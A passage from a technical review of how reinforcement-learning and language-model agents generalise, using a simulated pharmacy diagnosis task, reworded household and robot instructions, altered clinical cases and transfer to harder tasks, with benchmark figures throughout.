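GPT-4 is a partial exception. It worked alone, with one attempt and no notes, so it had no experience of any of the patients. Its accuracy of 0.82 is therefore closer to a measure of task generalisation than of wording generalisation. The experiment has no score for GPT-4 on practised cases, so it can't show how much the unfamiliar cases lowered its accuracy.

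That figure is also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other language models in the study from 2023 and 2024, so current models might well diagnose these patients better. But the reward calculation doesn't depend on the model, so a newer agent trained with the same reward would have the same reason to stop asking questions as soon as it could tell the training diagnoses apart.

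## How much does rewording disturb other agents?

New wordings hardly affected the pharmacy network, which still identified the right cause 99% of the time. Agents in other environments have done much worse. In tests from 2026, rewording the instructions cut household agents' success rates by between a fifth and a half, and cut those of many robot policies by about as much. The results differ partly because the researchers reworded different kinds of text.

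### Where wording can vary

An interactive agent reads the user's instruction, observations from the environment, and text supplied by the developers, which includes a prompt template and the names and descriptions of actions. PharmaSimText varies only the patient's replies, which are the agent's observations. Most earlier work on LLM agents varied the developers' text. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier robustness studies, of which six changed something like the prompt template or the action interface and two changed the instruction. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call software tools, has separate rewordings of the user's query, the tool descriptions and the parameter descriptions.

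Misreading an instruction can do more damage than misreading a reply, because the agent may pursue the wrong goal for the whole episode instead of losing one piece of evidence. The agent also has to match the names in an instruction to the ones its environment uses, which the pharmacy network never has to do.

The evidence on altered observations is mixed. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports that tool-calling agents with high success under normal conditions did much worse on 15,456 altered test instances, especially when the alteration affected what the tools returned. By contrast, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 15 models it tested coped well with reordered data fields, new date formats and renamed parameters, but that the models differed widely in how they handled reworded requests. These results may not conflict, because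 some changes to a tool's output remove or damage information and others only rearrange it. Neither kind of change closely resembles a patient saying the same thing in other words.

### Household chores, asked for differently

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent reads what is in a room and picks from a list of permitted actions. If the goal is to put a book on the side table, it might go to the dining table, find "book 3", and carry it to the side table. ALFWorld builds all its goals from twelve templates, two for each of six types of chore. Researchers normally train and test on the same templates, so an agent can get an excellent score without ever seeing a chore worded a third way.

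Kim, Song and colleagues built ALFWorld-Para to change only the wording of the goal. They took 226 goals from ALFWorld's standard "seen" test set and used Gemini 3 Flash to reword each one in 29 ways, giving 6,554 instructions. Nine of the rewordings change how the request is phrased, for example by using a different verb, asking a question ("is the book in the sidetable yet?") or giving a hint ("the sidetable is currently missing a book"). Two change the names of the objects, either by adding a word ("hardcover book") or by substituting a synonym ("novel"). The other 18 combine one change of each kind.

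Three people checked a sample of 328 rewordings. After the researchers settled the disagreements, 97.3% counted as keeping the original meaning. The failures include "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg, which the researchers deliberately left in.

They tested two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning with each of four RL algorithms: PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA. For comparison, they also tested five models with 7 to 24 billion parameters using only prompting. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of these agents.

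| Agent | Original goals | All rewordings | Object names kept | Word added to names | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 7B | 86.0 | 49.8 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 |
| GRPO, 7B | 75.8 | 50.9 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 |
| GiGPO, 7B | 95.8 | 61.8 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| StraTA, 7B | 92.1 | 62.5 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |
| GiGPO, 1.5B | 84.4 | 53.8 | 78.3 | 67.2 | 18.2 |
| StraTA, 1.5B | 91.6 | 53.2 | 84.4 | 71.3 | 7.0 |
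| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 82.1 | 60.1 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3-24B, prompted | 80.7 | 63.8 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |

Every model lost between 21% and 52% of its original score when the goals were reworded. GiGPO-7B fell from 95.8% to 61.8%, a relative loss of 35.5%. Its lead over the prompted Qwen3-14B shrank from 13.7 points on the original goals to 1.7 points on the reworded ones.

Rewording also changed some rankings among the RL algorithms. PPO-7B was ten points ahead of GRPO-7B on the original goals and one point behind it on the reworded ones. Among the 1.5B models, StraTA's seven-point lead over GiGPO became a 0.6-point deficit. Differences of a point or less are too small to establish a new order, but large leads on the familiar templates were clearly poor predictors of which model would do better on other wordings.

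The overall figures also depend on the mix of rewordings. Ten of the 29 types contain a synonym, ten add a word to the names and nine leave the names alone. Weighting GiGPO-7B's three results accordingly gives

(9 × 89.2 + 10 × 86.8 + 10 × 12.1) / 29 ≈ 61.8

The same agent would have scored about 88% without synonyms and 12% with only synonyms, so its 61.8% depends as much on the benchmark's mix of rewordings as on the agent. Questions and hints also lowered the score noticeably, but the other ways of phrasing the request made little difference.

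### Why a synonym does so much damage

Fine-tuning on twelve templates does not seem to have erased the models' knowledge of synonyms. Kim, Song and colleagues tested this by giving each model the benchmark's 111 substitute names, one at a time, and asking it to pick the matching label from a list of all 82 in the environment. Random guessing would be right 1.2% of the time. The fine-tuned 7B models matched nearly 80% of the names and the 1.5B models about half, almost the same as before fine-tuning. Most of the names the 7B models persistently got wrong were obscure, such as "range eye" for a stove burner.

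Each goal names two things, so an agent that matches each synonym correctly 80% of the time would get both right 64% of the time. GiGPO-7B also fails about a tenth of the time when the names are unchanged, so its expected success rate on the instructions with synonyms is roughly 57%. Its actual rate was 12%, so missing vocabulary explains only part of the loss.

The researchers then measured how often an agent picked up the target at steps where it could see the target and had not yet taken it. The fine-tuned agents did so at more than 90% of these steps with the original names, but at only 20% to 56% with synonyms. Pooling steps exaggerates the contrast somewhat. If an agent takes the object immediately in nine episodes but stays in front of it for 50 steps in the tenth, its rate is 9 out of 59, or 15%, despite nine successful pickups. However, the low success rates confirm that the problem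 is real.

So the agents could usually match the word when asked, and usually saw the object, but often failed to connect the two while acting. Kim, Song and colleagues call this a failure of binding and attribute it to the agent not being able to see everything in its environment. An agent sent to fetch a novel may find "book 3", but something labelled "novel" could still be in a drawer it hasn't opened. In training, waiting for the exact label was always right, because the instruction and the environment used the same names. Matching names letter by letter is a shortcut that works on both the training goals and the original test goals.

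Some of the hesitation is also defensible. The prompt for generating synonyms allowed subtypes, and its examples included "gala" for an apple and "merlot" for a wine bottle. A cautious person asked for merlot might also walk past a bottle of wine if they couldn't tell what type it was.

Fine-tuning raised the 7B model's success rate on instructions with synonyms from 4.4% to between 10.6% and 19.7%. The generalisation gap still grew because success with the familiar names rose much more.

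The pattern also appeared in ScienceWorld, a text environment with school science tasks, where 2,378 reworded instructions lowered the scores of four fine-tuned 7B agents by 10% to 20%. Their average score was 50.9 out of 100 on the original instructions and 29.9 with synonyms. Changing only the request left the average almost unchanged. Questions and hints did not lower scores this time, probably because ScienceWorld's instructions are several sentences long and the rewording affected only one step.

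### Translating the instruction for the agent

If the agent can do the chore but doesn't recognise an object's name, one remedy is to replace that name with a familiar one. BINDIntent, a program by Kim, Song and colleagues, does this without retraining the agent. For each object name in the instruction, it searches the labels the agent has seen so far for the closest match, using word vectors built partly from a database of relations between words. It accepts only exact matches at first, then looser ones with each step.

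The difficulty is deciding when to stop waiting for a better match. From the distances seen so far, BINDIntent estimates p, the probability that a label still unseen would be a worse match than the current best. If k places remain unexplored, the probability that the current best match survives them all is

P = pᵏ

With p = 0.9, this is 0.35 when ten places are left and 0.81 when two are left. The probability that BINDIntent has made the substitution by a given step equals the highest value P has reached by then. After the substitution, the agent reads an instruction with a familiar label and continues as usual.

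GiGPO-7B's success with synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6%, and its overall success from 61.8% to 77.4%. Across the fine-tuned agents, success with synonyms rose by 17.5 to 49.1 points, and the method added about 0.4 milliseconds per step. The prompted models gained less, and those with at least 14 billion parameters lost 2.8 to 4.2 points on instructions whose object names had needed no correction. When the researchers substituted the closest label straight away instead of waiting, GiGPO-7B's success with unchanged names dropped from 89.2% to 62.5%, because the agent often received the name of the wrong object before the right one had come into view.

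These gains show that the agents could still do the chores, but they are weaker evidence about the agents' own vocabulary, because the word vectors come from outside the agents. A variant tests that vocabulary better by having the agent's own language model decide, at every step, which of the objects seen so far the instruction means. This raised StraTA-7B's success on synonyms from 15.0% to 41.9% but GiGPO-7B's only from 12.1% to 23.9%, and it lowered the overall success of all four fine-tuned 1.5B models. The model that could match nearly 80% of names from a complete list was evidently much less reliable when the list was incomplete.

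### Robots that see everything

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on robot policies, and ALFWorld-Para later borrowed its scheme. The policies control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. All ten tasks start from the same scene, so a policy can only tell from the instruction whether to turn on the stove or move a plate. The researchers wrote 4,092 rewordings of 43 types, kept everything else fixed, and tested seven versions of recent models.

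Rewording lowered the models' success rates by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. The best model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, fell from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter fell from 98.2% to 46.3%. Synonyms for objects were again the main cause. Depending on the model, success was 20 to 51 points lower when the instruction used another name for the object, even a common one such as "range" for "stove".

This makes it harder to attribute the household agents' failures entirely to closed drawers. The robot sees the scene from the start and has no reason to wait for a better match, yet it still fails when given synonyms. A more general explanation seems to be that both groups of agents were trained on a single name for each object. Uncertainty about unseen objects probably makes the problem worse in ALFWorld.

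A wider range of training tasks didn't help either. One model lost 33.2 points, and a version trained on four times as many tasks lost 32.4. Training on more wordings of the same tasks might work better. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to split robot demonstrations into shorter steps and describe these in varied language. They report better performance on unseen tasks and goals. The pharmacy network was also trained on varied language, with eight wordings of every reply. Kim, Kim and colleagues chose not to test such training because machine-written training paraphrases might overlap with those in their benchmark. The same kind of overlap might affect the pharmacy experiment.

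### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

When a robot fails on a reworded instruction, it may have attempted the right task clumsily or attempted the wrong one. In 80% to 96% of the failures in LIBERO-Para, the arm's path was further from the average successful path than that of any successful run. Kim, Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had misidentified the task, although an arm that wavered without pursuing any one task could also end up far from the right path.

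Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, gave each model the same image with a reworded instruction and with each of the ten original instructions, then checked which original produced the most similar movement. The closest match was the correct original in 94% of cases for π0.5, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% by chance. The reworded instructions therefore still often steered the models towards the right task. But SmolVLA completed only 4.5% of the reworded tasks, so a movement can resemble the right one and still fail to complete the task.

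Next, they ran VLA-Adapter on reworded instructions but replaced the language features entering the last block of its action network with those from the original instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%. This shows only that the robot performs well when those features are right. It does not prove, as Yin and Zhang claim, that the information about the task survived the rewording and the action network mishandled it, because the replacement features already contained the correct task.

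Another of their experiments supports the claim much better. They used eight of the tasks to identify 32 directions in the model's internal features that separate original wordings from rewordings, then removed those directions while the model worked on the remaining two tasks. Success rose from 11 to 18 episodes out of 20 (55% to 90%). Removing directions can't add information about which task to do, so the model must already have had that information, obscured by the effects of the wording. The sample is small, but a jump of that size is unlikely to be luck.

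Yin and Zhang's fix gives the instruction to a separate, frozen text encoder that never sees the image, and retrains the action network from scratch on the original instructions only. VLA-Adapter's success rate on the reworded instructions rose from 46.8% to 70.9%. Adding the encoder while leaving the old language input in place raised it only to 47.3%, so the extra language knowledge alone doesn't explain the improvement. π0.5, which was already fairly robust, gained only two points.

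An agent may fail on an unfamiliar word because it doesn't know the word, or because it knows the word but doesn't use that knowledge while acting. The failure rate doesn't distinguish the two. To diagnose a single failure, a tester can ask the model what the unfamiliar word refers to, then restore the familiar word and run the episode again. If the model answers correctly and the second run succeeds, it knew the word but didn't use that knowledge. If it answers wrongly, it needs to learn the word. By this standard, the 7B household agents mostly fail to use what they know, while the 1.5B agents, which recognise only about half the names, have both problems.

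Robot policies have improved since these tests. *CoBoVLA* (2026) describes a model with 0.25 billion parameters that succeeds on 81.1% of the LIBERO-Para instructions, 10.3 points below its score on the original ones. The paper tested each rewording only once, whereas the earlier results average five runs. The model's starting score of 91.4% is also lower than that of most competitors, so the small drop slightly overstates its robustness. Still, robustness to wording evidently doesn't require a large model. Other kinds of robustness don't guarantee it either. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model that coped best with a broad set of disturbances, many of them visual, came only fourth on reworded instructions.

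### Frontier models

The agents discussed so far are small, and most were trained on a narrow set of instructions. Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest test of frontier models, covering 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and working with files. They had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The rewording hurt some models much more than others, and the latest models generally did modestly better than their predecessors. The researchers still list sensitivity to rephrasing among the weaknesses that remain after two years of progress.

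Their measure is the success rate on the rewritten tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, with any value above 1 counted as 1. This cap makes models look slightly more fragile than they are. If rewording had no effect, chance would push the ratio above 1 about as often as below it, but the cap would remove only the increases. Chance plays a large part here, as the same study found that agents often fail when they retry a task they have already solved, with the wording unchanged.

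The rewritten tasks aren't always equally hard, either. In one example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one rewording names Paris. An agent given that version has less to work out, so errors like this would make agents seem less sensitive to rewording than they are.

*PersistBench* (2026), where the model doesn't act over several steps, found that rewording had mostly small effects. It measures, among other things, how often a model lets stored memories leak into a context where they don't belong. On 50 reworded samples, the failure rate fell from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (one sample) and rose from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro (four samples).

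None of this tests frontier models on synonyms for objects they have to find, which is where the small agents failed. Mistral-Small-3-24B, the largest model in ALFWorld-Para's main comparison, was not fine-tuned on the templates. With synonyms, it kept 58% of the success rate it had with the original object names, compared with 14% for GiGPO-7B. A frontier model would probably keep more, unless it was fine-tuned on the twelve templates.

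## What happens when a known case has a different answer?

A test of subtask generalisation changes the correct answer, whereas rewording a reply leaves it the same. The agent therefore has to notice the reply that conflicts with its earlier episodes, then name a cause that has never earned it a reward for this patient.

The only direct evidence from the pharmacy comes from Radmehr and colleagues, who remark that their RL agent favoured familiar diagnoses in early trials. They give no numbers and don't describe the set-up, so the size of this seen-answer bias is unknown. However, the way the agent is rewarded gives good reasons to expect a large bias.

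### Is it primacy bias?

Radmehr and colleagues say their observation agrees with earlier research on primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit its first experiences in a way that harms the rest of its learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

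A second experiment showed that the later data were not the cause. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, but a fresh network given that agent's stored experience soon performed well. Nikishin and colleagues therefore suggest periodically resetting the last layers of the network while keeping the stored experience. On a set of 26 Atari games, this raised the average score (leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results) from 0.38 to 0.48.

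Primacy bias is a poor fit for the pharmacy, because it occurs when early experience keeps a network from learning from later experience, and a held-out diagnosis never appears in training. After a reset, the network would relearn the same preference from the same stored episodes. Primacy bias could matter if the agent later received some episodes with the new diagnosis, because a network trained for a long time on the old diagnoses might be slow to learn from the new episodes.

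### Gout on the list, and always wrong

Suppose the agent trains on the joint-pain case with gout held out. Each patient is equally likely to have osteoarthritis, a muscle sprain, tendonitis or bursitis. If gout stays on the list of answers, the agent can still choose it, but loses a point each time it does. The expected rewards below ignore discounting and the small penalty for each question.

| What the agent knows | Naming a cause that is still possible | Naming gout |
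|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −0.5 | −1 |
| Two of the four causes remain | 0 | −1 |
| One cause remains | +1 | −1 |

Gout is the worst choice even for an agent that has asked no questions, and the agent soon stops trying it. With the scores in the first row, the exploration rule picks gout 13% of the time at the starting temperature of 1, but less than 0.2% of the time once the temperature has fallen to 0.1. Removing the penalty for wrong answers wouldn't solve the problem, since a random guess among the other four would then be worth 0.25 and gout would be worth 0.

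Now a patient with gout describes a sudden attack in the big toe. The conversation is unfamiliar, so the network has to extrapolate all five scores. In training, the right score for gout was −1 whatever the patient said, so the simplest thing for the network to learn is a constant −1. The scores for the other four causes depend on the replies, because each of those causes was sometimes right. The network will pick gout only if all four of those scores fall to about −1. Its accuracy on gout patients is therefore likely to be near 0%, well below the 20% from guessing.

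It is hard to call this a failure of learning, because gout was never the cause in training and the agent learned a rule with no exceptions. To pass the test, it must break that rule based on a few replies.

The agent may not get those replies. Suppose gout and bursitis give the same reply about where the pain is, and that reply was enough to identify bursitis in training. The agent will then answer bursitis without asking the question that would distinguish the two.

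### Gout added for the test

The developers could instead remove gout from the list during training and put it back for the test. Training would then never have penalised the agent for naming gout. The network can still score gout because it reads each answer as text.

That score depends on where fastText places the word "gout". FastText builds a word's vector partly from sequences of letters, so "tendonitis", "bursitis" and "osteoarthritis" probably get some similarity from their shared ending. "Gout" is linked to them only by appearing in similar texts. If its vector lies near that of "osteoarthritis", gout will tend to score well for the same patients as osteoarthritis, which doesn't help tell the two apart. To distinguish them, the network would have to learn how disease names relate to symptoms in general, and it has only four names to learn from.

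The accuracy on gout could therefore be anything, and a high figure might be luck. A network that happened to score gout highest for everyone would diagnose every gout patient correctly and everyone else incorrectly. To catch this, the test has to include patients with the familiar diagnoses too.

### The same bias in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition call this kind of test generalised zero-shot learning. A classifier trains on pictures of some classes and has only descriptions of others, such as lists of attributes. It must then choose among all the classes, seen and unseen. *A Unified approach for Conventional Zero-shot, Generalized Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning* (2017) explains that the scores become heavily biased towards the seen classes because training used only those. One set of results in *Bi-Adversarial Auto-Encoder for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) shows 74.1%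 accuracy on seen classes and 14.1% on unseen ones on the aPY dataset, compared with 85.6% and 51.4% on AwA2.

To stop a good score on seen classes from hiding a bad one on unseen classes, *Generalized Zero-Shot Learning via Synthesized Examples* (2017) uses the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

H = 2 × A_seen × A_unseen / (A_seen + A_unseen)

For aPY, the harmonic mean is 23.7%, while the ordinary average is 44.1%. In the pharmacy, an agent that correctly diagnoses 99% of patients with the four trained diagnoses but never diagnoses gout would have an overall accuracy of 79% and a harmonic mean of zero.

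*Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) points out a weakness in the harmonic mean. The mean measures each method at one fixed degree of bias, and methods differ in how biased they are. The alternative is to vary a correction between seen and unseen classes from one extreme to the other, and measure the area under the resulting curve of seen against unseen accuracy.

The same correction could show whether a pharmacy agent is only biased against answering gout or can't recognise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network scores osteoarthritis at 0.9 and gout at −1.0 for an osteoarthritis patient, and at 0.3 and −0.8 for a gout patient. Subtracting 1.5 from the score of every trained diagnosis makes both answers right, provided the other three causes score low. This would show that the network could already distinguish the two patients and that the bias caused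 the error. If osteoarthritis outscored gout by 1.9 for both patients, no correction could get both right. The size of the correction would have to be set using another held-out diagnosis, since tuning it on gout would use the answer the test is meant to withhold.

### Small edits that change the answer

Another way to test for this bias is to edit a familiar item just enough to change its answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of items close to an original item, each with its own correct answer. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. The five joint-pain diagnoses nearly form a contrast set, because the patients share many replies. An agent that never diagnoses gout could get four of the five right, which would give it 80% accuracy and zero consistency.

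For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Both versions stayed close to the original text but had a different answer. The original method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
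| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple edits changed the answer too, but did these models little harm. The large losses came when the familiar method stopped working. Some of that loss came from ordinary difficulty, because the hard versions also needed more advanced mathematics. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 errors on hard versions of problems that the model could solve in an easier form. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods.

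In one problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three also have a speaking order, and the first speaker must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker must therefore be in the middle, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

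Current models are far better at mathematics than these older ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Showing a model the original problem with its solution could hurt its performance on the hard version, because the model followed the example and missed the difference. That finding still matters for agents that keep notes.

### Language models and altered patients

Language models that diagnose patients have mostly not been trained on the particular case in front of them. Their version of the bias comes from general training, in which certain symptoms usually go with certain diseases. Several recent tests change a decisive detail in a familiar presentation.

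Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the largest such test, *MedEinst*, which has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They chose patients for whom two diseases were almost equally probable, then had a language model replace the findings that favoured the correct disease with findings that favoured the other. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1% of them. The main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often a model that diagnosed the original patient correctly gives the altered patient the same diagnosis.

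GPT-5 got 54.3% of the originals right. For the altered versions of those patients, it kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time, found the new one 29% of the time, and named a third disease 19% of the time. Choosing randomly between the old and new diagnoses would have produced equal shares, so GPT-5 leaned towards the old one.

Some of that lean comes from how the measure selects pairs. It counts only pairs where the model gets the original case right. Suppose a model always picks pneumonia over bronchitis, whatever the findings. The measure then keeps the pairs that start with pneumonia, all of which the model fails, and drops those that start with bronchitis. The trap rate shows that the model responded too little to the changed findings, but it can't show that the model was sticking to an earlier answer, because the design never gives it one.

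*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) found much lower failure rates on 217 clinician-written pairs of cases about the health of mothers and children. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each failed about 26% of the altered cases whose originals they had answered correctly. The measure has the same name as in MedEinst but counts any wrong answer. GPT-5's rate in MedEinst would be 71% by that standard. The models in MamaBench are newer and the cases are different, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement is due to the models.

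Adewuyi and colleagues describe these failures as fixation on the original diagnosis, but their counts for an older model, GPT-4o, cast doubt on that. In one version with access to reference texts, it failed 61 of the 155 altered cases (39%) where it had got the original right, and 26 of the 62 (42%) where it had got the original wrong. If getting the original right made the model more likely to repeat that diagnosis, the first rate should be clearly higher. It seems more likely that the altered cases were simply difficult.

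*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) describes a third test, with 100 questions in which a familiar clue leads to the wrong answer. For example, a patient on blood thinners might seem to have a brain bleed but has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. Every model except R1 dates from 2024 or earlier, so this comparison is also out of date.

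### Stopping before the decisive reply

All three tests give the model the whole case at once. In a conversation, the agent may decide before it receives the changed reply, which doctors call premature closure. It may also receive that reply and still keep its first idea, which is anchoring.

Premature closure seems to explain a large part of the errors. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) took cases where a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early, and gave that model the evidence up to the point where the case could be solved. The models then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,035 cases piece by piece to 11 models and told them to wait until they had enough information before answering. More than 55% of the answers still came within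 the first two turns.

However, the models in that study could revise their answers. On the cases from MedQA, a set of exam questions, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.5% of the time and its final ones 94.8%. Changes from wrong to right were up to 10.6 times as common as changes from right to wrong. In the pharmacy, naming a cause ends the episode, so an agent that answers too early cannot correct its answer.

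Anchoring still occurs in newer models. When *CLIMB* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 patients with two equally severe conditions, the model was about twice as likely to find the one whose symptoms came up first in the consultation. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), an evaluator describes a model that kept its diagnosis of a transplant complication even after it had biopsy results that could identify a rarer cancer. It would be useful for a pharmacy test to record whether the agent asked the question whose answer had changed. If it did and still gave an old diagnosis, better questioning alone won't help.

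### Detecting an unfamiliar patient

Radmehr and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to detect when the RL agent is outside its training experience and use that signal in deciding how the agent works with the language model. *Bias-Awareness for Zero-Shot Learning the Seen and Unseen* (2020) mentions similar work in image recognition that trains separate expert models for seen and unseen classes.

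The existing hybrids would need a different rule for resolving disagreements. In one of them, the network takes over from GPT-4 if none of GPT-4's suggestions ranks high enough by the network's scores. If GPT-4 suggests gout and the network has learned to score gout at −1, this rule gives control to the network when it is least reliable. A detector should instead let GPT-4 make the final choice.

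The detector would also have to distinguish a new diagnosis, which changes a few replies a lot, from a new wording, which changes every reply slightly. The network adds all the exchanges into one vector, where these changes may look alike, so comparing each reply with the replies from training would probably work better. Even that fails if the agent stops after a reply that gout shares with bursitis, because nothing unusual has appeared yet. The detector therefore needs an agent that asks more questions than the network does on its own.

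Language models don't reliably detect when the right answer is missing from their options. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. GPT-5.4 still chose an option 64% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 81%. A prompt that stressed safety lowered these figures to 42% and 65%. An agent with gout missing from its list would face the same problem. If gout is on the list, the task is easier because the model only has to recognise the right answer.

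A more direct check is to change the findings and see whether the diagnosis changes too. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) does this to identify which findings matter most. The edits need checking, though. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models for 900 small edits that would change the answer to a clinical question, and the most common failure, with 385 instances, was an edit that left the answer the same.

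### Learning from a few episodes

The second remedy is meta-reinforcement learning guided by a language model. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related problems so that it can adapt to a new one within a few episodes. In the pharmacy, the agent would get a few episodes with gout patients before the test.

An ordinary RL agent hardly explores by the end of training, so it would use those episodes to try the familiar causes, perhaps several times each, before it tried gout. A language model could suggest gout in the first episode and spare the agent these failures. The agent would still have to learn from the reward, and primacy bias could slow that learning.

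Chen and colleagues tested a related idea without retraining the model. Their agent, based on Qwen3-32B, checks the evidence for each candidate disease in a fixed series of steps, and can also draw on stored reasoning from training cases it solved. The steps alone lowered the trap rate from 43.5% to 38.3%, and adding the stored reasoning lowered it to 33.8%. But with the stored reasoning, the agent replaced the old diagnosis with other wrong ones, so among patients whose original case it got right, the share of altered cases it also got right went from 36% to 35%.

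Adaptation also changes what the test measures. Once the agent has earned a reward for diagnosing this patient with gout, that answer is known, and further gout episodes show how quickly the agent learned it. Testing subtask generalisation after that would require another diagnosis that the agent has never seen rewarded for this case.

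## What carries over to an entirely new case?

An agent can't reuse an old answer in an entirely new case, but it may still benefit from facts about the world, habits of inquiry or familiarity with the interface. Some of these apply more widely than others. Knowing how the pharmacy game works helps with every pharmacy patient but not in a web shop, while a habit of asking before answering might help in both.

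How much carries over should depend on how far the new case is from training. The closest cases come from the same source, such as another patient written by GPT-4 from the same Swiss curriculum. Cases from another source, such as a real pharmacy's records converted for the same game, are further away. The rules stay the same, but the mix of illnesses and the way patients describe them may differ. Handling either kind of case is task generalisation. Cross-environment transfer is further still. Radmehr and colleagues did not set out to test any of these, so the evidence comes from other agents.

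### Harder tasks in a familiar environment

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* covers five text environments: ALFWorld (doing household chores), WebShop (finding a product that matches a request), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving around a grid to reach objects). The researchers split the tasks in each environment into easy and hard, based on the average score of a 7-billion-parameter language model before RL. They then used RL to train one copy of the model on the easy tasks and another on the hard ones. The table gives both copies' scores on hard test tasks.

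| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |

In WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard tasks by 60 points, which is 94% of the 64-point gain from training on the hard tasks themselves. The share was about the same in ALFWorld and BabyAI, 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. Tasks were sorted by the untrained model's scores, so some counted as hard only because the model had bad luck on them, and this makes its starting score on hard tasks slightly too low. But a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model that wasn't used for the sorting rose from 10.6 to 75.3 on the hard WebShop tasks, so luck can explain very little of the gain.

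Whether these hard tasks are new cases depends on what counts as a case in a web shop. If every request for a product is a case, then all the test tasks are new, and success on them is task generalisation. But two requests for different shirts have far more in common than a pharmacy case about a baby's diarrhoea and one about an adult's joint pain. The tasks are also called hard because the untrained model scored poorly on them, not because of their content, so a hard chore in ALFWorld might be a familiar type of chore with the object in the last place the agent looks. The closest equivalent in the pharmacy is probably a new patient with a familiar complaint who needs more questions. A stricter test would hold out a whole type of chore or a whole department of the shop.

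Most of what carried over was probably familiarity with the environment. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, and an agent can learn to avoid those commands from easy chores as well as from hard ones. In BabyAI, training on easy tasks cut the 3B model's average episode from 10.8 steps to 4.2. In SearchQA, the untrained 7B model already answered 80% of the easy questions, so the interface was hardly the obstacle and there was less to learn about it. Each hard question requires a particular fact, and finding one fact rarely helps an agent find another.

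### Notes from earlier episodes

An agent that keeps notes can carry some of what it has learned to a new case without retraining. In *CLIN*, Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2023) built an early agent of this kind on GPT-4 and tested it on the science tasks of ScienceWorld. After each attempt, GPT-4 wrote down lessons of the form "X is necessary to Y" or "X does not contribute to Y", adding "may" or "should" to show how certain each lesson was. The GPT-4 agent in the pharmacy kept notes in much the same form.

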